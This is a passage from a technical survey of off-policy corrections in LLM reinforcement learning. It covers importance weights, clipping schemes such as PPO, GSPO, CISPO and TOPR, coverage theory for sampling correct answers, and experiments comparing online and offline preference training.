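The weight of a whole answer is the product of the ratios of its tokens. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if the ratios at different positions are independent, the variance of the weight is

(1 + χ₁²)(1 + χ₂²) ⋯ (1 + χ_T²) − 1

where χₜ² is the chi-square divergence at token t and T is the length. With the same divergence at every token, the effective sample size is therefore a fraction 1 / (1 + χ²)ᵀ of the batch.

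A divergence of 0.001 per token is small. It corresponds to a learner that gives two options 51.6% and 48.4% where the sampler gave them 50% each. The effect on whole answers is as follows:

| Tokens in the answer | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

When answers are 10,000 tokens long, a batch would need about 22,000 of them to be worth one on-policy answer. At this length, the logarithm of an answer's weight is roughly normal, with mean −5 and standard deviation 3.2. The median weight is below 0.01, and the most heavily weighted answers, about one in 1,300, hold half of the total weight. Most batches contain none of these answers and produce an update that is too small, while an occasional batch produces a huge one.

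This growth does not depend on the assumption of independence. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives an exact formula that scales the divergence at each token by the squared weight of the text before it. If the divergence at each token is 0.001 whatever text comes before it, the formula gives the same numbers as the table. In training runs with Qwen3-4B, Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the log-weight grew with the square root of the token's position, as expected under independence.

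### Token weights

A common remedy is to weight each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone, which avoids multiplying the ratios together. With a divergence of 0.001 per token, the effective sample size over tokens is 99.9% regardless of answer length, so it is of little use for judging the effective sample size over whole answers.

Token weights give the gradient of a different objective. Han and Hu show that these weights correct the choice of each token, but the text before the token and the continuation after it still follow the sampler's distribution.

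Suppose an answer starts with method X or method Y. The sampler completes X correctly 20% of the time and Y 50% of the time, but the learner now completes X correctly 90% of the time. With token weights, the rewards for choosing X still reflect the sampler's continuations, so the average update moves the learner towards Y. Whole-answer weights would increase the influence of samples in which X went well and move the learner towards X.

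When the learner and sampler are close, the two objectives nearly agree, and a small enough improvement in one also improves the other. But this guarantees only that the new policy is better than the sampler. Han and Hu point out that if engine mismatch makes the sampler worse than the current learner, an update can satisfy the guarantee and still lower the learner's reward. The bias can grow with the square of the answer's length, according to Li (2025) in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of an open-source training library.

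Zhang and colleagues propose an intermediate method, CTPO, which weights each token by the product of the ratios up to and including it. Later tokens cannot affect the probability of reaching the current one, so leaving out their ratios removes noise without adding bias. The proof assumes that the advantage depends only on the text so far. In the experiments, however, every token received the reward for the complete answer. The later tokens in that answer still came from the sampler, so the practical method keeps the bias in the example with X and Y.

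CTPO also needs limits on its weights. With fixed limits of 0.5 and 5, up to 20% of late tokens fell outside and almost no early ones did, so CTPO widens the limits with the square root of the token's position. Qwen3-14B trained this way averaged 58.8% on four maths competitions, against 55.5% with GSPO (described below) and 54.6% with GRPO. CTPO with fixed limits scored 55.7%, so most of its lead over GSPO in this comparison came from widening the limits.

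### Clipping in PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO use token ratios and add a limit. With ρ for the token's ratio and A for its advantage, they maximise

min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip moves ρ to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside. A typical ε is 0.2. Fakoor and colleagues work out the two signs of the advantage separately.

If the advantage is positive, the expression becomes min(ρ, 1 + ε) A. With ε = 0.2, training raises the token's probability until it is 1.2 times the sampler's. Beyond that, the expression is constant, so the token has no gradient. If ρ has fallen below 1 − ε, the token keeps its gradient, with weight ρ.

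If the advantage is negative, the expression becomes max(ρ, 1 − ε) A. With ε = 0.2, the token's gradient becomes zero once its probability falls below 0.8 times its probability under the sampler. If the token has instead become more likely, it keeps its gradient, and its weight ρ has no upper limit.

Clipping therefore removes the gradient from tokens whose probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes GRPO as zeroing the gradient of every token outside the range, but GRPO does this only above the range when the advantage is positive and only below it when the advantage is negative.

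The bias falls mainly on rare tokens. A token that rises from 1% to 1.3% has a ratio of 1.3, which puts it outside the range, so it stops contributing to the gradient. A token that starts at 90% can never exceed a ratio of 1.11. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that low-probability tokens tended to lose their gradient after the first update on a batch. Among good tokens still inside the range, those whose probability has already risen get more weight. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) describes this as a self-reinforcing loop, because a higher probability leads to a higher weight in the next update, while good tokens that have fallen behind get less and less weight.

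### One ratio for the whole answer

GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) gives all tokens of an answer the same weight, the geometric mean of their ratios:

(π(y) / μ(y))^(1/T)

If every token has a ratio of 1.01, an answer of 1,000 tokens has an importance weight of about 21,000, and an answer of 100 tokens has a weight of 2.7. GSPO takes the T-th root of the weight, where T is the number of tokens, so it gives both answers 1.01. The root controls the variance but also removes most of the correction. *VESPO* (2026) identifies the resulting bias as a length bias.

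GSPO clips this mean ratio by the same rule as PPO. If the ratio rises too far for a good answer or falls too far for a bad one, every token in that answer loses its gradient.

Another option is to keep the true whole-answer weight and discard answers whose weight falls outside a fixed interval. In the version that *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes, the tokens of a discarded answer still count in the loss average, so a batch with many rejections also produces a smaller update. This filter removes long answers more often than short ones. In Li's example, a ratio of 1.1 per token gives a weight of 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 13,800 after 100. The median weight falls with length, however, so long sampled answers are more often discarded because their weight is too small than because it is too large. Filtering on the geometric mean of the token ratios avoids most of this length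 bias, and Li suggests limits as tight as 0.999 and 1.001.

### Capped weights

CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation), which *MiniMax-M1* introduced, limits the weight instead of the objective. It multiplies each token's gradient by min(ρ, cap) and treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient. A rare token with a ratio of 10 still contributes, though with less than its full weight. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the same method with no lower limit, so a token's weight shrinks towards zero without a cut-off as the learner's probability for that token falls. This is desirable for bad tokens, but it also happens to good ones.

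Fakoor and colleagues choose the cap from the data. They set it to the effective sample size of the token ratios, expressed as a fraction of the batch. They also add a KL penalty that grows as this fraction falls. No token loses its gradient entirely, but the cap and the penalty both add bias.

Capping the weights makes the update depend on the baseline again. In the three-answer example, a cap of 2 reduces C's weight from 50 to 2. The exact update raises C's logit by 0.11 whatever the baseline. With the cap, C's logit falls by 0.13 if the baseline is 0, rises by 0.06 if it is the learner's mean of 0.78, and hardly moves if it is the sampler's mean of 0.544. A group-mean baseline estimates the sampler's mean. The example shows that capped whole-answer weights are biased, although Li's documentation lists them as unbiased.

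Han and Hu work out how much of this a better estimator can fix. With capped whole-answer weights, a group-mean baseline at least makes the average update independent of any constant added to all rewards. With capped token weights, such a constant also cancels, but another bias remains. The average weighted gradient at each position depends on the text so far, so its sum over an answer can be correlated with the reward. Marek and Ryabinin's *score centering* removes this bias by computing that average over the whole vocabulary at each position and subtracting it, but C would still have far too little influence.

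### Separating the sampler from the clipping reference

In ordinary PPO, the sampler is both the source of the data and the reference point for clipping. With old samples, these roles conflict. Suppose the sampler gave a good token a probability of 0.20, and the learner gives it 0.30 before the update begins. The ratio is already 1.5, so clipping removes the token's gradient at the first step.

Decoupled PPO, which Li traces to work from 2021 by Hilton and colleagues, uses a third policy, π_prox, a snapshot of the learner taken just before it trains on the batch. With r = π / π_prox, the objective is

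(π_prox / μ) · min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The first factor corrects for the sampler, and the clipping limits only the movement since the snapshot. The token in the example now starts with r = 1 and a weight of 1.5. Age alone no longer excludes a sample, but a token still stops contributing to the gradient when its probability has moved too far during the current batch, on the same side as in PPO.

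In language model training, both factors are usually token ratios, so the bias of token weights remains. Most systems also cap the first factor. Computing the snapshot's probabilities takes an extra pass through the model. If each batch gets only one update, the learner still equals the snapshot at the time of the update, so the clipping never takes effect and, as Fakoor and colleagues note, the method reduces to capped token weights.

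Li also describes the common mistake of using r alone and leaving out the first factor. This treats the samples as if they came from the snapshot, so it doesn't correct for engine mismatch or lag.

### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

The methods so far apply the same kind of weight to good and bad answers, although clipping limits that weight from above for good answers and from below for bad ones. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) argue that the two need different weights. They motivate their method, TOPR, with the problems that arise when answers aren't weighted at all.

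Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, the sampler is fixed, and there is no baseline. Unweighted REINFORCE then maximises

Σ_correct μ(y) log π(y) − Σ_wrong μ(y) log π(y)

The first sum has a maximum, but the second term can increase without limit because log π(y) goes to minus infinity as a wrong answer's probability goes to zero. Training can therefore keep improving the objective by making one wrong answer less and less likely, which damages the model. On-policy training avoids this because an answer that has become unlikely rarely appears in the samples.

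The importance weight restores that protection, as it shrinks in step with π(y). For correct answers the same shrinking is harmful. A correct answer that the learner rarely gives gets a tiny weight, just when it needs the most reinforcement. TOPR therefore uses the weight only for wrong answers, with a cap of 1:

- correct answers: weight 1
- wrong answers: weight min(π(y) / μ(y), 1)

The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies the gradient at ratios of 0.4 and 3. PPO computes the ratio for each token, and TOPR computes it for the whole answer.

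| Method | Good, 0.4 | Bad, 0.4 | Good, 3 | Bad, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| PPO clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Discard outside 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| TOPR | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper bound if the weight on wrong answers can fall to zero, and that it has no upper bound if that weight has any positive minimum. For correct answers, TOPR in effect replaces the ratio x with 1 + log x, which is never larger than x. TOPR therefore maximises a lower bound on the true expected reward if all rewards are non-negative.

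TOPR has the same bias as described in the previous section. For a tabular policy with these rewards, its optimum is the sampler's distribution restricted to correct answers, which is also the optimum if the developer discards the wrong answers. Any benefit from the wrong answers must come from faster learning or from generalisation between prompts.

The experiments suggest the benefit is real. Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, with 16 answers to each of 7,473 problems, and on MATH, with 32 answers to each of 7,500. The starting model generated all the answers, and the learner made one pass over them with no KL penalty, so training became more off-policy as it went on.

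On GSM8K, unweighted REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs had no final answer in the required form. PPO made little progress because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR. Training on the correct answers alone was stable but substantially less accurate than TOPR. TOPR's advantage came mainly from problems the model had rarely or never solved in repeated attempts. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the starting model's pass@1.

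The balance between correct and wrong answers mattered a great deal. If a share p of the answers is correct, a baseline c changes their effective share to

p (1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p) c)

Accuracy on both benchmarks peaked when this share was about 10–20%. For a dataset that is half correct, a 20% share requires a baseline of 0.6, well above the mean reward of 0. Arnal and colleagues' language models collapsed with baselines at or above the mean. TOPR can work with such a baseline because its weights on wrong answers shrink as the model becomes less likely to produce them.

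The evidence for weighting correct answers fully is more limited. Le Roux and colleagues also tested a version that capped the weights of all answers at 1. When the effective share of correct answers was small, TOPR recovered and the capped version did not. When the share was high, the two performed almost equally, and the capped version had the best single result by a small margin. The full weight therefore seems to improve robustness more than peak accuracy.

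Exact whole-answer weights matched TOPR in the default setting, where answers had at most 512 tokens and a limit on the size of each gradient hid the problems caused by variance. When the researchers loosened that limit and made 60% of the data wrong answers, training with exact weights raised the share of invalid outputs from 12% to 31%. TOPR still improved on the starting model.

They also repeated the procedure for several rounds, sampling new answers from the latest model each time. On GSM8K, pass@1 reached 75.4% with uniformly drawn answers and 79.6% when the data included at most one correct answer per problem and the rest were wrong. Separately, they trained the 8B model to judge a 70B model's solutions to MATH problems. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, and the share of judgements that the software could not read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%.

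These results are from March 2025 and come from a small model with short answers. For answers of 10,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.001 per token, the median whole-answer ratio is below 0.01. TOPR would then give most wrong answers almost no weight, even when the learner has barely changed. Correct answers would keep their full weight, so training would be close to supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers.

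## Theory: how likely the sampler must be to produce a good answer

Reweighting changes how much a sampled answer affects the update, but it cannot add an answer that the sampler never produced. On a hard problem, how long the sampler takes to produce its first correct answer can matter more than the choice of update rule.

### Sixteen tries at a rare answer

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training draws 16 answers each time it visits the problem. The chance that a visit produces at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.16%. On all other visits the 16 rewards are equal, so GRPO gets no reward signal from the problem. A run that visits the problem ten times has about a 1.6% chance of producing a correct answer.

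| Success rate per answer | Chance that 16 answers include a correct one | Average visits until the first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 15% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 625 |

The difficulty is in sampling a correct answer. When one does appear, it has a large effect. If one answer out of 16 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong answer about −0.26.

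A long correct answer can be in the model's support, meaning its probability is above zero, but outside the effective support, meaning it is too unlikely to appear in the samples a run draws. This can happen even when no single step is unlikely. If a solution depends on 20 choices and the model makes each one correctly half the time, the whole solution has a probability of about one in a million. A run that draws a few hundred answers per problem will almost certainly miss it.

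### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with the *coverage coefficient*:

C_cov = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Here π* is the target policy, π_ref is the starting model, and the maximum is over all prompts and answers. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the starting model to get a good one by chance. In the earlier three-answer example, the sampler gives the best answer a probability of 1%. The coefficient is 100 for a policy that always gives that answer, and 47 for the KL-penalised optimum, which gives it 47% of the time.

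The coefficient is a maximum, so one badly covered answer can make it huge even if the good policy hardly ever gives that answer. The coverage profile avoids this by measuring the share of the good policy's answers that are badly covered. Chen and colleagues prove that this share determines how well best-of-N sampling works, where one draws N answers and keeps the best. The shortfall in reward, compared with the good policy, is of the same order as the profile at N.

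They also found that the usual pre-training loss predicts coverage poorly, because the loss depends on the average log-ratio between the data distribution and the model, while coverage depends on the extreme ratios. On a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data to the model kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence had a worse pass@N than one chosen by a procedure designed for coverage.

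### Why offline preference training needs more coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage to distinguish DPO, which trains on stored pairs of answers, from online methods that sample from the learner. It proves that DPO needs *global* coverage, meaning that the ratio π / π_ref stays below a fixed limit for every policy π the learner could become. If the learner could become any policy, every answer must have a reasonable probability under the starting model, π_ref, and no language model comes close to that. Online methods need only *local* coverage, which applies the limit to policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref.

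The counterexample has three answers, and the starting model gives the third zero probability. DPO uses β log(π / π_ref) as an implicit reward and fits it to the preferences in the data. Suppose β is 0.1 and the fitted values for the first two answers are each 0.01 too low. The fit is nearly perfect, but each probability is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, of what it should be. Since probabilities sum to 1, the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which nobody has scored. The KL divergence from the starting model is then infinite.

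An online method trains a reward model on the same pairs, but it also samples from the learner and measures the KL penalty on those samples. If the learner starts to give the third answer, the penalty rises immediately. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′, the learner's KL divergence stays below 2R′/β, and local coverage is enough. If the outputs are unbounded, the online method fails on the same counterexample.

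Local coverage can still require a very large number of samples. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, so the learner can settle on an answer that the starting model gives once in 485 million samples.

On-policy samples can help even when nobody scores them. Song and colleagues also added unlabelled samples from the learner to DPO, using them only to estimate the KL penalty. On a summarisation task with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence from the starting model fell from 69 to 49.

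### Each update improves the next sampler

When the learner is also the sampler, the coverage that matters changes as the learner improves. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a version of DPO that, in each round, draws new pairs of answers from the current learner, obtains preferences between them, and fits the learner to that batch. They assume that the probability of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. They also assume a *linear softmax* policy, in which the answers have fixed numerical features and training changes only the weights on those features.

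Let r be the distance between the learner's weights and the target's, and let C(r) be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within that distance. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a round with n pairs gives

r_next² ≈ C(r) / n

C(r) is at most e^(2r) and falls to 1 as r goes to zero. A better learner therefore collects more informative pairs, which improve it further.

Suppose C(r) equals e^(2r), the learner starts at a distance of 4, and each round has 3,000 pairs. With on-policy sampling, the distance falls to about 1.0 after the first round, 0.05 after the second, and 0.02 after the third. A learner that drew all 9,000 pairs from the starting model would only get to 0.58, and would need about 8 million pairs to match the on-policy result.

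In the worst case, any learner restricted to the starting model's samples needs at least on the order of C/ε² pairs to reach a distance ε, where C is the coverage at the start. On-policy DPO needs about C ln(R/ε) or R²/ε² pairs, whichever is larger, where R is a limit on the size of the weights. With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, the restricted learner needs at least about 100 million pairs and on-policy DPO needs about 1 million. Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation because the factor multiplying C falls from 1/ε² to ln(R/ε).

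The separation concerns the learner's final accuracy. Both kinds of learner need about C pairs before they start to improve reliably. With only 100 pairs per round, the formula above gives a distance of 5.5 after the first round, which is larger than the starting distance. On-policy sampling therefore speeds up learning once good answers appear, but it does not make the first ones appear sooner. Kim and colleagues can remove the dependence on C by mixing in samples from a specially designed distribution, but constructing it requires the features of every possible answer.

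### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies the same question for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In its setting, each prompt has exactly one correct answer of N tokens from a vocabulary of size k, and only a complete match earns a reward of 1.

The features are fixed, as in the analysis of on-policy DPO, and training changes only a final linear layer. The features must satisfy a *margin* condition, which means that some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token at least γ above every other token whenever the text so far is correct. A larger γ makes the task easier to learn.

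The update is REINFORCE with no baseline and no importance weights, so the learner trains only on correct samples. The learner's weights start at zero, and the analysis uses the starting model, or *base model*, only as a sampler. The theorems therefore describe what a sampler has to provide.

If the sampler gives the correct answer with probability at least α on every prompt, training with one answer drawn per prompt needs about 1/(α γ² ε) samples to bring the error down to ε. This is because the learner needs about 1/(γ² ε) correct answers, and each takes about 1/α draws.

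A more economical scheme checks the learner's own answer first. Only if that answer is wrong does it draw more, from an equal mixture of the base model and uniformly random text, until one is correct or a limit is reached. The learner makes only about 1/γ² mistakes over the whole run, so the number of reward checks is about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

With α = 1/10,000, γ = 0.1 and ε = 5%, the first scheme needs about 20 million checks and the second about 1 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

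Real prompts vary in difficulty, so a single α does not describe a base model. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu replace it with the *likelihood quantile* at ε. This is the success probability that the base model exceeds on all but a share ε of the prompts. Suppose a base model answers 80% of prompts correctly with probability 20%, another 15% with probability 1%, and the last 5% with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. The cost then depends on how low the developer wants the error to go:

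| Target error | Likelihood quantile | Reward checks at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | about 900 |
| 10% | 1% | about 11,000 |
| 3% | 10⁻⁴⁰ | about 10⁴² |

Training can reach 10% error while ignoring the hardest prompts, but to reach 3% it has to find correct answers to some of them. Random guessing finds any answer of N tokens from a vocabulary of size k in about kᴺ tries. This puts an upper limit on the number of tries needed, but for 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32 the limit is about 10¹⁹³.

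In the worst case, this number of checks is provably close to the minimum for any algorithm that learns from whole-answer rewards and can sample from the base model, so a better update rule would not help. Better supervised pre-training would not help in the worst case either. With n labelled examples, the base model's error is about 1/(γ² n). On the hardest tasks, its likelihood quantile at any smaller error is no better than random guessing. These tasks have almost no prompts that the base model occasionally answers correctly, which are the prompts where reinforcement learning needs few checks.

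### Rewards for each step

The number of tries grows exponentially because the sampler must guess a whole answer before learning whether any of it was right. A *process reward* instead scores the text after each step. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's version, a checker tests after every token whether the text so far matches the correct answer. The search can then try tokens until one passes, keep it, and move on to the next position. With this reward, even random guessing needs only about N·k tries, or 4,096 in the example above.

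The requirement on the base model becomes much weaker too. The number of tries now depends on the probability of the least likely token in the correct answer, given that the text before it is correct. A model that gives each of 128 correct tokens a probability of 50% has about a 3 × 10⁻³⁹ chance of producing the whole answer in one try, but it finds each token in about two tries.

They illustrated this on a synthetic task with 128-token answers, a vocabulary of 32 and prompts clustered around 32 centres. After supervised training, the model's probability of giving the correct answer was below 10⁻¹² for four of the centres. On-policy training with whole-answer rewards made no progress on those four in 4,000 steps of 1,024 samples, while process rewards raised the average probability of a correct answer on them. About half a million of the samples would have gone to these four centres, so the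 expected number of correct answers was less than one-millionth.

They also drew 64 answers per problem from Qwen3-8B and its base model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The post-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile at larger values of ε, but below some threshold both quantiles were zero. This fits the theory, but 64 samples are too few to distinguish a rare answer from one that is practically impossible. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of producing no correct answer in 64 tries. Measuring pass@k at larger k tests this more directly.

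The theorem assumes a checker that never makes a mistake. It also assumes there is only one correct answer, so that every partial answer is either right or wrong. A partial mathematical proof often isn't clearly right or wrong.

### Few rewards but many samples

Foster and colleagues count reward checks separately from the samples the algorithm draws, because reward checks can be more expensive than sampling, for example when people do the scoring. An algorithm can draw many answers and request rewards for only a few informative ones.

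For linear softmax policies, the number of reward checks need not depend on coverage. The SpannerSampling algorithm draws pairs of answers from the base model and requests their rewards only if the pair's features differ enough from those of earlier pairs. The number of checks then grows with the number of features and the required accuracy.

The number of samples does depend on coverage. They prove that any algorithm in their framework that avoids scoring a large part of all possible answers needs at least about C_cov samples in the worst case, up to a limit set by the KL penalty. Their proof uses a problem with one good answer hidden among many. The algorithm must either draw about C_cov answers from the base model to find it, or search for the right weights directly, which takes a number of tries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Ordinary on-policy training scores every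 answer it draws, so poor coverage increases both the number it draws and the number it scores.

As with process rewards, working token by token can help, because the ratio π*/π_ref can be at most 2 for every token and still reach 2ᴴ for an answer of H tokens. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computation depends on the ratio for single tokens, even though it checks rewards only for complete answers. It saves and revisits partial answers, and it requires the optimal policy to have the same linear form at every token. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's exponential lower bound for whole-answer rewards doesn't contradict this result, because they assume only a margin along the correct answer.

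### How far the results carry over to real models

All these theorems about linear models keep the features fixed, but training a real network changes them. Training on easier problems can then raise the model's success rate on harder ones in ways the theorems do not capture. If that rate rises from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of finding a correct answer among 16 samples rises from 0.16% to 15%. However, Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning changes large models almost as if their features were fixed.

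Most real tasks are also less clean than the margin condition requires. A maths problem usually has many acceptable solutions, so the relevant α is their total probability. Noisy rewards and ambiguous tasks may have no margin. Even when a margin exists, nobody knows γ for a real model, so the formulas do not predict how many samples a particular run will need.

The worst-case lower bounds prove that some tasks require exponentially many samples, but they don't show how common such tasks are. A language model trained on a lot of mathematics does much better than uniform guessing even on problems it rarely solves, so kᴺ is seldom a realistic estimate. The estimate of 1/α samples to find a correct answer is more likely to hold in practice, because it follows from basic probability and does not depend on the features or the margin.

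### Errors that compound with length

Coverage also matters within an answer. A learner trained on text it didn't write is trained only on the *prefixes*, or partial answers, in that text. When it later writes its own answer and makes a mistake, it reaches a prefix that wasn't in the training text, so its next step is more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability e at each step of the author's text, and in the worst case gets everything wrong after its first mistake. The expected number of wrong steps in an answer of H steps is then about eH²/2. DAgger, a standard algorithm from robotics, has the learner write the prefixes and an expert supply the right next step for each, so training includes the situations that follow the learner's mistakes. If the learner can recover from a single mistake after a limited number of wrong steps, the expected total then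 grows only in proportion to eH.

With an error rate e of 1 in 10,000 per step, lengthening the answer from 100 to 1,000 steps raises the worst-case number of wrong steps from 0.5 to about 48. If the learner trains on its own prefixes and each mistake makes only one step wrong, it rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) derives the same pattern for an agent that carries its history from one episode to the next. The bound on the agent's total error grows with the square of the number of episodes if it trains on another policy's histories, but only linearly if it trains on its own.

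The quadratic bound comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), who found a three-state task that attains it. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that ordinary maximum likelihood training can avoid it. A model that fits every token of the expert's answers also fits the distribution of whole answers, and the closeness of its distribution to the expert's directly limits how much reward it loses.

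The paper's strongest result assumes that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and that the learner's model class includes the expert's policy. If the total reward per answer also has a fixed limit, the learner's shortfall in reward depends on the number of examples and the size of the model class, but not separately on the answer's length. Without further assumptions, learning from the learner's own prefixes cannot improve on this in the worst case. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with episode length.

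### When the teacher or the student is imperfect

On-policy distillation still often beats supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text in practice. One possible reason is that the student cannot represent the teacher exactly. In that case, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that next-token training can multiply the smallest achievable error by a factor proportional to the answer's length. It also suggests that an efficient method is unlikely to do substantially better in the worst case. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) varied episode lengths from 50 to 450 steps in control tasks where the learner sees only part of what the expert sees. Its results suggest that the learner's inability to represent the expert contributes more to compounding errors than a shortage of examples does.

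Another reason is that the teacher makes mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that at each step the teacher follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and a noise distribution otherwise. The student should match the good policy. At η = 5%, a 100-step answer is free of noise only 0.6% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer practically never. They prove that if the student learns from the teacher's complete answers, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with length in the worst case. If the student writes the prefixes and the teacher supplies only the next step, the teacher's earlier noise no longer affects the text, and the number of examples needed grows at most with the square of the length.

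Sriraman and colleagues tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher corrupted at a 20% rate, and on GSM8K, with a teacher sampled at temperature 4. On-policy distillation did much better than offline training in both cases. With clean teachers, the two methods performed similarly.

Having the student write the text does not always help. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) prove in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that text from the teacher can be enough to reach the best possible rate for minimising reverse KL, and that common on-policy objectives can fail. In their counterexample, a bad student often visits a situation that a good student would almost never reach but would handle badly. The good student therefore looks worse when both are judged on the bad student's text, so training that starts with the bad student never leaves it.

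They correct this with importance weights on prefixes, capped at 1, so that a candidate's mistakes count less in situations it would rarely reach. The correction works if the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. If it supplies only the probability of the token the student sampled, on-policy distillation can need many more samples, because a low probability is evidence against that token but doesn't show which token would be better. Training on text the teacher generated avoids this problem because that text contains the tokens to which the teacher gives high probability.

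## Experiments that change only where the samples come from

The theorems so far describe simplified learners, so they can't show how much the source of the samples matters for a real language model. An experiment can test this by keeping the starting model, the prompts and the loss the same, and changing only the source of the answers or the order in which the model trains on them.

It is hard to change only the source of the samples, because answers from another source also tend to differ from the learner's own in quality and variety. In most of the studies below, quality, variety or both change along with the source. The language models are also small by current standards, from 360 million to 11 billion parameters.

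### Online and offline preference training

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared two versions of IPO, a close relative of DPO. For each pair of answers the loss is

( β · [ log (π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log (π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)) ] − ½ )²

With β = 0.1, the loss is zero when the learner's odds of giving the preferred answer over the rejected one are e⁵, or about 148, times the starting model's. The offline version takes its answer pairs from a fixed dataset, while the online version samples both answers from the learner.

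An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the stored pairs and later evaluated the trained models, in place of human judges. The online version had no access to this model during training and used a smaller preference model trained on the same stored pairs. Both versions therefore started from the same information about preferences. This makes an advantage for online training less obvious than in a game, where new samples bring new true rewards.

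The policies were T5X models with 770 million parameters, and the four tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations. In both versions, the win rate rose and then fell as the learner moved further from the starting model. At the same KL divergence, online training generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four tasks. Tang and colleagues searched over learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline version but used one fixed setting online, so careful tuning of the online runs can't explain the gap.

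One possible reason is that the online run sees a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair from the online run and trained a new offline learner on them. Training on the pairs in their original order should reproduce the online run, because the same updates start from the same weights. It did, but only when the data matched token for token. Losing one or two batches, or splitting the same text into different tokens, made the learning curves diverge drastically.

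They then shuffled the saved pairs, so the offline learner received the same answers the online run had produced, but in random order. It did little better than with the ordinary dataset. Light shuffling made no difference, but performance dropped once the shuffling passed a certain amount. Performance in these runs depended on the answers coming from a model close to the learner as it was when it trained on them.

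On the chatbot conversations, however, training on shuffled data came close to the online result. It also matched online training when the loss raised the probability of the preferred answer and ignored the rejected one. With larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and shuffled training narrowed on two of the three tasks tested. Training on the ordinary offline dataset caught up more slowly.

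Training offline on better answers did not close the gap with online training. Tang and colleagues sampled both answers in each pair from the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, and used the large preference model to label the pairs. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. Pairs that included an answer from the starting model worked better, even though that answer was usually worse.

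The loss helps to explain this because it depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so whatever makes both answers good cancels out. The learner can also reduce the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. In the experiments, the preferred answers in the dataset became less likely in every run, and most of all in the offline runs. The lost probability has to go to other answers, as in Song and colleagues' counterexample for DPO. An online learner soon samples those answers and gets feedback on them, while an offline learner never does.

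### When fresher samples help

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues varied the age of the samples in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). In their main PPO runs, each update used 64 answers, but the sampler drew 64, 128, 192 or 256 at a time. With 256, the fourth update on each batch used answers from a policy three updates old.

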